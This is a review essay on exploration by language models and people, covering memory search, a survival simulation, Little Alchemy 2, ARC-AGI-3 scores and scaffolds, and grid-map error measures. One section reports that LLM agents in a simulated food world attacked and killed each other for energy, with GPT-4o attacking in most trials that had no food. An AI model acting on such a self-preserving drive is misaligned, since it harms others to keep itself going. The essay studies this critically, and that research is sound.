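Psychologists also describe memory search as foraging. People asked to name as many animals as they can tend to list several from one group, such as pets, and then switch to another, such as sea animals. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared lists from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People's successive answers were further apart in meaning and less predictable than any model's, and their lists ranged more widely overall. Changing the temperature could bring a model close to people on one of these measures, but no setting matched them on all three. The conditions were not quite equal, because people had three minutes, while the models had no time limit and played someone with a given occupation.

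In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) studied the internal activity of small open models as they named animals. In four of these models, they could estimate which concepts were most active before each answer. A model became more likely to switch to a different group of animals as its 25 most active concepts included fewer unnamed animals from the current group. The researchers also found directions in the models' internal activity that were linked to switching, and made switches more or less frequent by pushing the activity along them.

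This may be the best evidence of something like patch-leaving in language models, since it draws on more than the finished lists. It still does not show that the models compare the current yield with an average, as the theorem requires. It is also unclear whether people do. Human memory search fits the theorem's pattern, but *Predicting and Explaining Human Semantic Search in a Cognitive Model* (2017) reproduces the basic pattern with a random walk through a network of related words, which tends to stay among closely linked words and eventually moves out without any rule for leaving. *Towards a Path Dependent Account of Category Fluency* (2024) likewise notes that random-walk models and models with deliberate switching both predict behaviour that fits the theorem.

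### A simulated world with visible food

The problem of inferring a strategy from its resemblance to animal behaviour also affects a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* They based it on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple creatures gather food on a grid. Eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, controlled agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 from a piece of food, and died when they ran out. The prompt listed the positions of nearby food and explained the rules, but gave the agent no goal.

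The agents gathered food competently, and collected two to three times as much energy when the prompt gave coordinates as when it drew a map in text characters. When the rules allowed, agents also reproduced, shared energy and in some cases killed each other for it. In trials with two hungry agents and no food, GPT-4o attacked 83.3% of the time, but only 16.7% of the time after the researchers added a sentence saying that it was a player in a simulation game. (Those percentages fit five and one out of six trials, so they are rough.)

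Masumori and Ikegami report that the agents travelled long distances more often than a random walk would, and conclude that the agents' movement resembled area-restricted search. Many animals search this way, turning often and staying close by after finding food, then moving on in straighter lines when they find none.

Beating a random walk is weak evidence of a search strategy. A random walker keeps doubling back, so after 16 steps it is typically about 4 cells from its starting point, while a walker that moves in a straight line is 16 cells away. An agent that walks to food it can see will also move in straighter lines than a random walker, even without a search strategy. Testing for area-restricted search would require comparing how agents moved just after finding food with how they moved after a long stretch without any. A simple program that always walks to the nearest visible food would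 also have been a more useful comparison than a random walk.

In another experiment, most of the food grew in two areas. Agents run by GPT-4.1-mini settled there once they had plenty, while those run by GPT-4o kept moving around the grid. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this movement as a persistent drive to explore. They may be right, but the food grew back and the agents already had more than they needed, so neither model could be judged against a best time to leave.

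### Little Alchemy 2

A forager looks for more of the same thing, whereas in open-ended discovery each find also changes what the explorer can try next. In the video game Little Alchemy 2, for example, players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to make new ones. Fire and water make steam, which they can then combine with other elements. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (1.3%) produce anything. Unlike players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, Little Alchemy 2 players know how combining works, but they have to find out which pairs succeed.

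*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared four models from 2024 with the records of 29,493 human players. Each model run lasted 500 trials, and its prompt included the rules, the elements found so far and the history of attempts.

| Player | Mean number of elements discovered |
|---|---|
| o1 | 177 |
| People | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
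| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

The human figure is an average for the first 500 trials, but 90% of players stopped before reaching 500. The records contain about 4.7 million trials, or 159 per person. If the average includes the people who stopped early, as it appears to, then people found slightly more than GPT-4o with about a third of the attempts. In that case, GPT-4o was further behind people than the table suggests, and o1 was less far ahead.

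### Empowerment and uncertainty

Finding many elements depends on choosing ones that lead somewhere. The study uses the word empowerment for how many further discoveries an element opens up. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. Pan and colleagues calculate the empowerment of a combination as follows:

empowerment of A + B = P(A + B works) × the sum, over all elements i, of P(the result is i) × empowerment of i

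Suppose an element's empowerment is the number of new elements it can lead to. A pair with a 50% chance of producing "human", and otherwise nothing, would score 0.5 × 83 = 41.5, while a pair certain to produce "alien" would score 1. The actual estimates come from a neural network that other researchers built for an earlier study of human players. Pan and colleagues then raised an element's value when a combination with it produced something new, and lowered it slightly after a failure.

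Uncertainty depends only on how often the player has used an element:

uncertainty = √(log T / (number of times chosen + 1))

Here T is the total number of trials. After 100 trials, an unused element scores 2.15 and one chosen nine times scores 0.68. The score is similar to the bonus in the UCB rule, so preferring high scores is a form of directed exploration. It leads players to try elements they have rarely used, whether or not those elements are promising.

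The researchers then used regression to find out what guided each player's choices. For every trial, they used the trial number and each element's uncertainty and empowerment to predict whether the player would choose it. A large weight on empowerment means that the player tended to pick elements likely to lead to further discoveries. People gave empowerment substantial weight, and o1 gave it even more. GPT-4o and the Llama models gave it almost none and relied mainly on uncertainty.

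Raising the temperature increased the weight on uncertainty but had no significant effect on the weight on empowerment. At higher temperatures the larger models repeated themselves less, but most of the new pairs they tried failed, since few random pairs work once the list of elements is long. Their scores improved only moderately.

The weight on empowerment may reflect more than looking ahead. An element's value rises after a success, so a player who simply reuses whatever has just worked could also get a higher weight. Choosing promising combinations also requires predicting which ones will work, so a low weight may reflect poor predictions as much as a lack of interest in the future.

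### Do models think too fast?

To explain why the weaker models neglected empowerment, Pan and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text through 80 successive layers. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activity as separate units, and looked for the units most correlated with uncertainty and with empowerment. The strongest correlation with uncertainty was 0.73, in layer 2, and the strongest with empowerment was 0.55, in layer 72. The unit that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1. The researchers conclude that the model thinks too fast, in the sense that it decides before it has processed empowerment.

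The evidence for this is weak. A model's output comes from its last layer, so information that appears in layer 72 can still change the choice. The researchers' own intervention suggests that it does: switching off the empowerment unit reduced the weight on empowerment further. The signal in layer 1 may also just reflect the elements' names. Early layers mostly carry information about which word is present, so if a model keeps choosing the same few elements, their names alone will predict its choices. In the smaller Llama model, the best predictor of choice was in layer 15 of 32, well after the uncertainty signal in layer 7, and switching off the empowerment unit had little effect.

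A looser version of the claim is that models explore badly when they answer without reasoning first. Time to think probably helps, but it does not account for o1's score of 177. The success of o1, which reasons at length before each answer, is evidence that thinking helps, as is the roughly human-level score of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model added later. But R1 also deliberated at length and found far fewer elements than o1. In one example it considered dozens of ideas, settled on "city + water", and got nothing. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step, reflect and follow a hint about strategy brought its average to 43, which was not a significant improvement, although with so few runs the test could easily have missed one.

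Knowledge of the game might explain why o1 found a new element on roughly one trial in three. Little Alchemy 2 is popular, and players have published lists of its recipes online, so o1 may have seen many of them in training. A model that remembers recipes will pick pairs that work and lead to others, and those choices would look like empowerment in the regression. The other models had probably seen such lists too, so exposure alone would not explain the difference, but o1 may have been better at recalling the recipes when it reasoned. Pan and colleagues did not test a version with invented names and new recipes, which could have separated memory from exploration. Such a version would also remove the ordinary knowledge that people use, such as the fact that fire heats water, so the fairest test would use new recipes that still make sense.

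### Whether sampling is curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (November 2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue that current language model agents explore stochastically rather than curiously. They start from the fact that a model's weights do not change while it is in use, so the model is a fixed function that turns the text in its context into probabilities for the next token. Raising the temperature, sampling many answers and picking the best, or retrieving documents changes the function's input or how the program samples from its output, but not the function itself.

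Their other premise is a definition, which they take from decades of work on curiosity in reinforcement learning. A curious agent:

- predicts how its environment will respond to its actions;
- improves those predictions from what it observes during the run;
- chooses actions partly for how much they are likely to improve its predictions;
- keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

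In open-ended work, an agent also has to choose what to investigate. Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent studying a new material. A stochastic explorer generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order, while a curious one works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment that will best distinguish between the hypotheses.

A model's predictions can improve within a run as results accumulate in its context, even though its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first two conditions, but argue that it does not make the agent choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement is lost once the context is gone.

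Like a model with fixed weights, UCB is a fixed function from past results to the next choice, yet its exploration is directed. Fixed weights therefore don't rule out exploration with a purpose, and the argument has to rest on how agents behave, where the evidence is mixed. In the stable two-machine task that researchers gave to people and models in 2025, more reasoning made models give more weight to uncertainty, though this result comes from fitted parameters, which can mislead. An agent can also keep what it learns by writing notes to a file. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that existing memory systems don't choose actions for what the agent would learn from them.

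They also concede that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, we can conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. This claim is weaker than their main one and easier to defend. To test for curiosity, they propose offering an agent several actions of similar value to the task and seeing whether it prefers the most informative one. The Horizon task does something similar with slot machines.

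Researchers could also train agents to act this way. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, rewarded an agent for observations that improved the later predictions of a separate model, which learned only from its context. They proved that this reward can approach the true information gain when the result of an action does not depend on the current state, as in many experiments. When the result does depend on the state, no practical reward of this kind is accurate in general. Observing the current state helps the model predict the next one, even if it reveals nothing about how the world works, and the agent is rewarded for that improvement too.

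Amayuelas and colleagues also cite evidence that agents overlook what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions into the environments of three agent benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email, they saw documentation for a command that returned the solution in over 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's rate of use rose from 11% at low reasoning effort to 37% at high. These agents may have lacked curiosity, but some may have left the solution alone because using it looked like cheating. Testing agents with useful clues that don't resemble an answer key would help separate these explanations.

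### Agents that set their own tasks

In the last of the conditions above, an agent has no assigned task and has to choose what to investigate. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) tested this with an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The agent could read and write files, run code and keep notes from one run to the next. When given no task, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker and several programs to test for square numbers. The researchers point out that such exercises are common in training data.

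The agent explored its own directory only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. It also repeated tasks when it had not recorded doing them. Asking it to save each task with the action and outcome gave the most varied results, so at least some of the repetition came from poor notes rather than a lack of ideas. The study reports observations of one small model, with no human comparison.

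Molinaro and colleagues gave a potion game to both people and stronger models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose easy potions, with two ingredients instead of four, more often than people did. Many people worked through the possible recipes in order, so they didn't have to remember every failure, and none of the models did this to a similar extent. The models' main differences from people remained when the researchers replaced potions and ingredients with invented words, and when GPT-5.4 played on the same screen that people had used, so neither familiar words nor the text format can explain them.

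## ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions

Players of ARC-AGI-3, unlike those of Little Alchemy 2, start without knowing how the game works. Nobody tells them the rules or what counts as winning, so they have to explore to find out both. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests that compare machine and human learning, released the games in March 2026 and describes them in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

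The test has 135 turn-based games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players have up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) gives the example of ft09, a simple game in which clicking a square changes its colour and the player wins by making every square match the clues next to it.

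The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. They published 25 games and kept 110 private. Official scores for models come from 55 of the private ones.

### The human baseline

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Participants earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and about 20 minutes to finish it. A game could enter the final set only if at least two people completed all its levels.

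ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but any one person often fails. According to the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts on the public set, or 42%. All ten people who played r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

The baseline for each level is the number of actions one successful player needed. At launch, ARC Prize used the player with the second-fewest actions. It later switched to the median player, partly because one lucky choice could put a player near the top. If five people finished a level in 30, 40, 50, 70 and 120 actions, the original baseline would be 40 and the revised one 50.

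Both versions leave out everyone who failed to finish the level, so an agent that matches the baseline does better than the average person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score on the public games at about 48%.

### The scoring rule

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with the baseline:

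level score = (human baseline actions / agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 50 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent scores (50/100)² = 25%. With the original baseline of 40 in the example above, it would have scored 16%. The foundation stops an agent that takes five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

An agent that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. The original cap was 100%, so a player who beat the baseline on every level but one could not reach a perfect score. The formula in the technical report applies the 115% cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.

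The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. The score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the first level can earn at most 1/21, or about 5%. If it needed three times as many actions as a human, it would earn (1/3)² × 1/21, or about 0.5%. A score below 1% can therefore come from an agent that regularly completes the introductory level but no others.

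### Exploration, planning or both

Only actions in the game count towards the score, so an agent can reason at length, run code or try out plans in a simulation without penalty. People had nearly the opposite incentives, because pressing a key took a moment, while thinking used up their limited time. They also earned a bonus for finishing games, but not for using fewer actions. Some of their extra actions may reflect these incentives more than slowness in working out the rules.

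The score also combines the actions a player spends learning the rules with the actions spent carrying out a plan. Suppose the baseline is again 50 actions. One agent learns the rules in 20 actions but then takes 80 to win, while another takes 70 to learn the rules and then wins in 30. Both score 25%, although the first needs better planning and the second needs better exploration. The foundation also estimated the fewest actions that someone who already knows the rules would need for each level. Subtracting that number from a player's total would give a rough estimate of the actions spent exploring, but the official score doesn't use it.

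Planning can make a large difference by itself. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scaffold in which the agent writes its theory of the game as a program. The scaffold checks the program against every past move and uses it to search for a plan. It then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction. In one level of the game ls20, the player has to change a symbol to match a target before running out of energy. Without the planning tool, Claude Opus 4.8 entered this level with a program that reproduced all 252 past moves it was checked against, but took 233 actions to finish. With the tool, it took 65, which makes the score thirteen times as high before any cap.

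Exploration matters too. The scaffold that Courtis and colleagues built records what happens when the agent applies each action to each type of object in a given situation. It then gives each combination a priority for further testing:

priority = 1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (1 + number of tries)

An untried combination scores 1, and one that has produced the same outcome nine times scores 0.1. A combination that has produced one outcome five times and another four times scores 0.5. The games contain no randomness, so mixed outcomes mean that the agent has overlooked something. This is directed exploration, and the priority score serves much the same purpose as the uncertainty bonus in UCB.

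With this guidance, Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the public games and completed 160 of 183 levels. Without it, the model scored 58.2% and completed 126 levels. It often failed the others because it repeated familiar actions and never tested the one it needed. Random exploration produced too little useful evidence and often disrupted good plans. Exploration may not account for the whole 20-point difference, because the same records also help the scaffold organise its program.

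Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, argues that the public games don't test exploration because trivial strategies can solve every one of them, ten with a single blind action. That is hard to reconcile with each game having at least six levels. Liew also found a software flaw that bypasses 18 of the games in one step, and saw an error message just before every win by one model on ft09. These findings probably reflect faults in the software more than what the games require.

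### From below 1% to 100%

The technical report gives the scores at launch, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists most of the later ones.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Between March and July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Between March and July | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
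| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard scaffold | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two scaffolds used in September. The standard one lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the older parts of a long conversation. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

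Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff expected people and AI to keep differing in action efficiency, because even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. They now say this is still true of brute-force methods, but that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands how a game works.

The score does not account for the cost of a model's thinking. The 99.9% result cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted.

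High scores are also far from universal. In the autumn of 2026, Grok 4.7 scored 10.05%, a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.81% and Inkling 2 Small 2.55%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score required the Provider Adapter.

### What went wrong in the early runs

For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff used AI coding tools to compare 160 replays with written solutions, then checked the findings by hand. They found three common failures:

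- The models noticed what an action did but not how it fitted into the game. In cd82, Opus 4.7 learned within six steps that one action turned a container and another poured or dipped paint, but never combined the two to recreate the target pattern.
- They mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, the game of bouncing a ball against bricks.
- They completed a level without learning why they had won. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept a version of that belief on the second level and never recovered.

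The two models also tended to fail differently. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 considered many theories, sometimes including the right one, without committing to any. These patterns resemble the early bandit failures of settling on one button too soon and of trying every button without using the results.

Agents can also struggle to abandon a familiar theory of how a game works. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an agent is misled by a game's resemblance to one it knows, and each action it takes on that basis reinforces the mistake. The replays fit this account, but they can't show whether the cause was poor exploration, poor perception of the grid or a loss of memory between actions.

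### Lost reasoning

OpenAI found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. This may well lead a model to return to ideas it has already rejected, as GPT-5.5 appeared to do.

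GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The model also used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but the foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed a similar effect. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% with the standard scaffold and 96.7% with the adapter. Those runs presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so keeping a usable record of the game probably mattered a great deal.

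The foundation originally refused to use special scaffolds for official scores because it wanted to measure the model, not the scaffold builder's ingenuity. According to an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer but still rules out scaffolds made for the benchmark. The foundation now reports scores for both its standard scaffold and the Provider Adapter.

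### Reading the grid

A person sees the game as a picture, but a model may receive it as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when it had only the numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with an image, and in 6 when it also had a description of the layout and could run code. The human baseline was about 10 actions.

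This was a single trial on one level, and Banwait's larger test gives weaker support to the conclusion that perception is the main obstacle. An agent built on a small open model scored 59.4% on the public games without the layout description and 63.5% with it. The technical report also gives evidence against a perceptual limit. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University, although the game's format was the same. But that scaffold let the model analyse past frames with code, so it may have helped it overcome a real difficulty in reading the grid.

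### The same models with better scaffolds

Zeng and colleagues tested three models from mid-2026, Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. With the basic scaffold, the models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. In ordinary coding tools, where they could keep notes and run programs, they scored between 45.4% and 62.3%. With Schema, they scored between 86.1% and 99.2%, and Fable 5 needed 57% as many actions as the human total. NVIDIA (2026) also reports that its agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

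Only the scaffold changed, so these results rule out a fixed inability to learn unfamiliar games. But the public games are easier than the private ones, and scaffold designers can study them. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game with the same Duke scaffold that had worked well on another.

A scaffold can also do some of the exploring. The one from Courtis and colleagues can point the agent to an untested action, so the model doesn't have to notice it without help. The Provider Adapter gives no such advice, so Astra's results on the private games are better evidence that a model can explore well by itself. Better models also raise scores. With the foundation's minimal scaffolds, OpenAI's score rose from 7.78% in July to 62.7% in September.

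The early models seem to have explored badly, but partly because the scaffold kept removing information about what they had already tried and what happened, which they needed to choose what to try next. No published experiment has separated the effects of memory, perception and the choice of actions for the models that scored below 1%.

### How people and successful agents play

An agent can match people's efficiency and still explore differently. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud during 144 successful runs on the public games and compared these runs with published records of agents. Both groups often tested specific hypotheses, but people tried things without a particular hypothesis more often than agents did.

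People also described rules more loosely than agents did. One participant noticed that an enemy followed the player's path, and planned to lead it on a detour without working out how far behind the enemy was. Such rough descriptions appeared in 50.0% of the human runs and 14.3% of 119 successful agent runs. The scaffolds may partly explain the difference, since two of the three in that comparison have the agent write its theory as a program, which requires exact rules.

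The agents identified 7.3% to 11.3% of rules before seeing them in action, compared with 4.0% for people. Both groups used familiar analogies about equally often, so drawing on known games did not by itself hold the early models back. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games but dropped the idea when it didn't work. However, Liu and colleagues included only successful human runs, so their comparison can't show how people get stuck.

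### What a perfect score leaves untested

In April 2026, the technical report listed limited exploration strategies among the reasons models did so much worse than people. By September, the best agents no longer explored worse than people on the same test. Many weaker models may still do so, as may stronger ones in scaffolds that discard their memory. Any claim about how well models explore should therefore specify the model, the scaffold and the task.

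The games also make some parts of exploration easier than elsewhere. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so a single test can reveal what it does. Unlike a bandit task, ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not test whether an agent returns to an option after an unlucky first result. Players can also recover from most mistakes by restarting the level or, sometimes, undoing a move. Since a level ends as soon as the player wins, the agent never has to decide whether to keep looking for something better. ARC Prize acknowledges that fixed rules and goals do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

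Familiarity may also have contributed to the high scores. The foundation suspects that developers trained models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for instance, used the right colour code for those puzzles although its prompt didn't mention it. Training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 could raise scores without making a model better at exploring other environments. There is no public evidence on how much of this training happened.

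Results on another test suggest that the skill doesn't carry over completely. In DiG-bench, a set of text games from August 2026, players must discover hidden rules and can lose lives for wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games with a basic scaffold, and it won 11 at medium reasoning effort and 19 at maximum.

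## Step-by-step records of agents at work

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts an agent's actions without separating those it used to learn a game from those it used to win. Researchers can try to separate them with a record of the whole run that includes every observation and the action that followed. This is difficult because the same action can serve different purposes. An agent that opens a file may be looking for something new or returning to something it already knows about. Researchers therefore have to work out what the agent could have known at each step, and whether it still had information to find or already had information it could use.

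One approach is to compare every action with the best possible one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) did this for an agent moving through grids and found that the share of best moves fell as the grids became larger and more cluttered. But when part of a map is hidden, several routes may be equally sensible, and an agent that takes a reasonable detour would score lower. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) instead compares the agent with a player who makes perfect use of whatever the agent has found. In one of its examples, the agent's regret, or shortfall from the best possible result, is 12, of which 3 comes from what it never found and 9 from failing to use what it had. This method requires calculating perfect use, which is rarely possible outside small environments.

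In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) flag only moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, so they don't need to know the best strategy.

### A map with hidden subtasks

In the task, the agent moves around a grid one cell at a time, looking for a goal and for the subtasks it has to complete first. It sees only its coordinates, the directions in which it can move, and any subtask in its current cell. Each subtask comes with a list of its prerequisites but not their locations. The agent completes a subtask on arrival if it has already completed the prerequisites. Otherwise it has to complete them elsewhere and come back. Subtask names are random codes such as D7UX, so a model can't guess the order from general knowledge. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or has made three times as many moves as there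 are open cells on the map.

A subtask is ready if the agent has found it, has since completed its prerequisites, and only has to return to it. What the agent should do next depends on which subtasks are ready and what it has not yet visited.

| Situation | What the agent should do | How a bad move counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is ready | Explore | Exploration error |
| The goal is ready | Go to the goal | Exploitation error |
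| A subtask is ready and no unvisited cells remain | Go to a ready subtask | Exploitation error |
| A subtask is ready and unvisited cells remain | Either | Both |

The cells worth reaching are therefore the unvisited ones, the ready ones, or both. Park and colleagues judge each move as follows:

- A move that enters an unvisited cell or completes a ready subtask is progress, and never an error.
- Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any cell worth reaching.
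- If there are several cells worth reaching and the move brings the agent closer to one of them, it is an error only if the agent is going over old ground.

To measure how much an agent retraces its path, they add up three counts since it last made progress: the loops it has closed, its crossings between the same two cells after the first two, and its visits to the same cell after the first two. A move that raises this total is an error. They allow two because, in the mathematics of exploring unknown networks, an efficient explorer crosses each link at most twice.

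The following path is adapted from one of Park and colleagues' examples. Three visited cells, A, B and C, form a corridor, with an unvisited cell beyond each end. Nothing is ready, so the agent should explore. It has just entered A for the first time, but it then paces up and down the corridor instead of entering the unvisited cell next to A.

| Move | Cell reached | Extra crossings | Extra visits | Total | Error? |
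|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 | B | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | C | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

Every move brings the agent closer to one of the two unvisited cells, so a test based on distance alone would never flag it. The count flags it on the fifth move, when the agent crosses between A and B for the third time and enters B for the third time.

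The rule is lenient, since it allows four pointless moves. It also detects too little exploration better than too much. Entering an unvisited cell always counts as progress, even when the goal is ready and lies in the other direction, so an agent could keep entering new cells long after it knew how to finish, without any of those moves counting as an error.

### Results for 13 models

Park and colleagues tested 13 models available in early 2026, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with 216 runs each. Models that made fewer exploration errors succeeded more often. A straight line relating success to the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounts for nearly all the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947, where 1 is a perfect fit). Exploitation errors had practically no relationship with success (R² = 0.006).

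Part of this contrast probably comes from the design. A failed run uses its whole budget of three moves per open cell, and at most a third of those moves can enter a new cell, so the rule can flag many of the rest. A successful run ends before such errors accumulate. An agent that finds nothing also has nothing to exploit, so it can fail with hardly any exploitation errors. The exploitation measure may also be noisier. In tests of GPT-4.1, exploration errors rose on maps that required more exploration, but exploitation errors did not clearly rise on maps that required more exploitation.

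Park and colleagues warn against using the error rates to rank models. Each rate is the number of errors divided by the number of moves that called for exploring or exploiting, and that number of moves depends on the agent's own path. For example, an agent that explores a map in 10 moves with 2 errors has an error rate of 20%, while a slower agent that takes 100 moves and makes 10 errors has a rate of only 10%. The same caution applies to the R² of 0.947, because it comes from comparing models. It is good evidence that successful agents retrace their steps less, but weaker evidence that better exploration makes them succeed.

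Agents with the same success rate can also explore differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal in every run, and explored about equally in the first half of their runs. After that, Gemini kept entering new cells on its way to the goal, while Opus tended to go straight there through cells it had already visited, even when a route through new cells was just as short. Knowing more of the map didn't help in this task once the agent could reach the goal, but Gemini would have started a second task on the same map with a better idea of the layout.

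How an agent explores also depends on the prompt. Park and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with an instruction to prioritise exploration, to prioritise exploitation or to balance the two, and with no such instruction. The instruction to explore led to the fewest exploration errors and the highest success rate, while the instruction to exploit led to the fewest exploitation errors.

A memory aid reduced both kinds of error. At every step, the scaffold gave the model a summary of the cells it had visited, the open cells it had not entered, and the subtasks that were ready.

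| Model | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Moves in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 with memory aid | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with memory aid | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |

Each row covers 27 runs, so GPT-4.1 went from 17 successes to 25. The model could have worked out everything in the summary from earlier messages, so much of what the measure counts as poor exploration was a failure to keep track of where the agent had been. The same seems to have been true in the early ARC-AGI-3 runs. The summary also partly guided the exploration, because listing the unentered cells is close to suggesting where to go next.

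Meaningful names had mixed effects. On four maps about cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45% when subtasks had names such as "Tomato Pasta" instead of codes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded 25% of the time either way, but with meaningful names it made more exploration errors and far fewer exploitation errors. As in the bandit tasks with named options, results from a test with neutral labels may be a poor guide to how the same model explores when it recognises the names.

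### Training that rewards only success

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Leap* that training two small models to complete tasks did not teach them to explore. They put agents into three text worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game with hidden recipes. They told the agents to find out as much as possible in up to 100 steps and gave them no other task. The researchers had listed in advance the places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should discover. Coverage is the share of that list an agent found.

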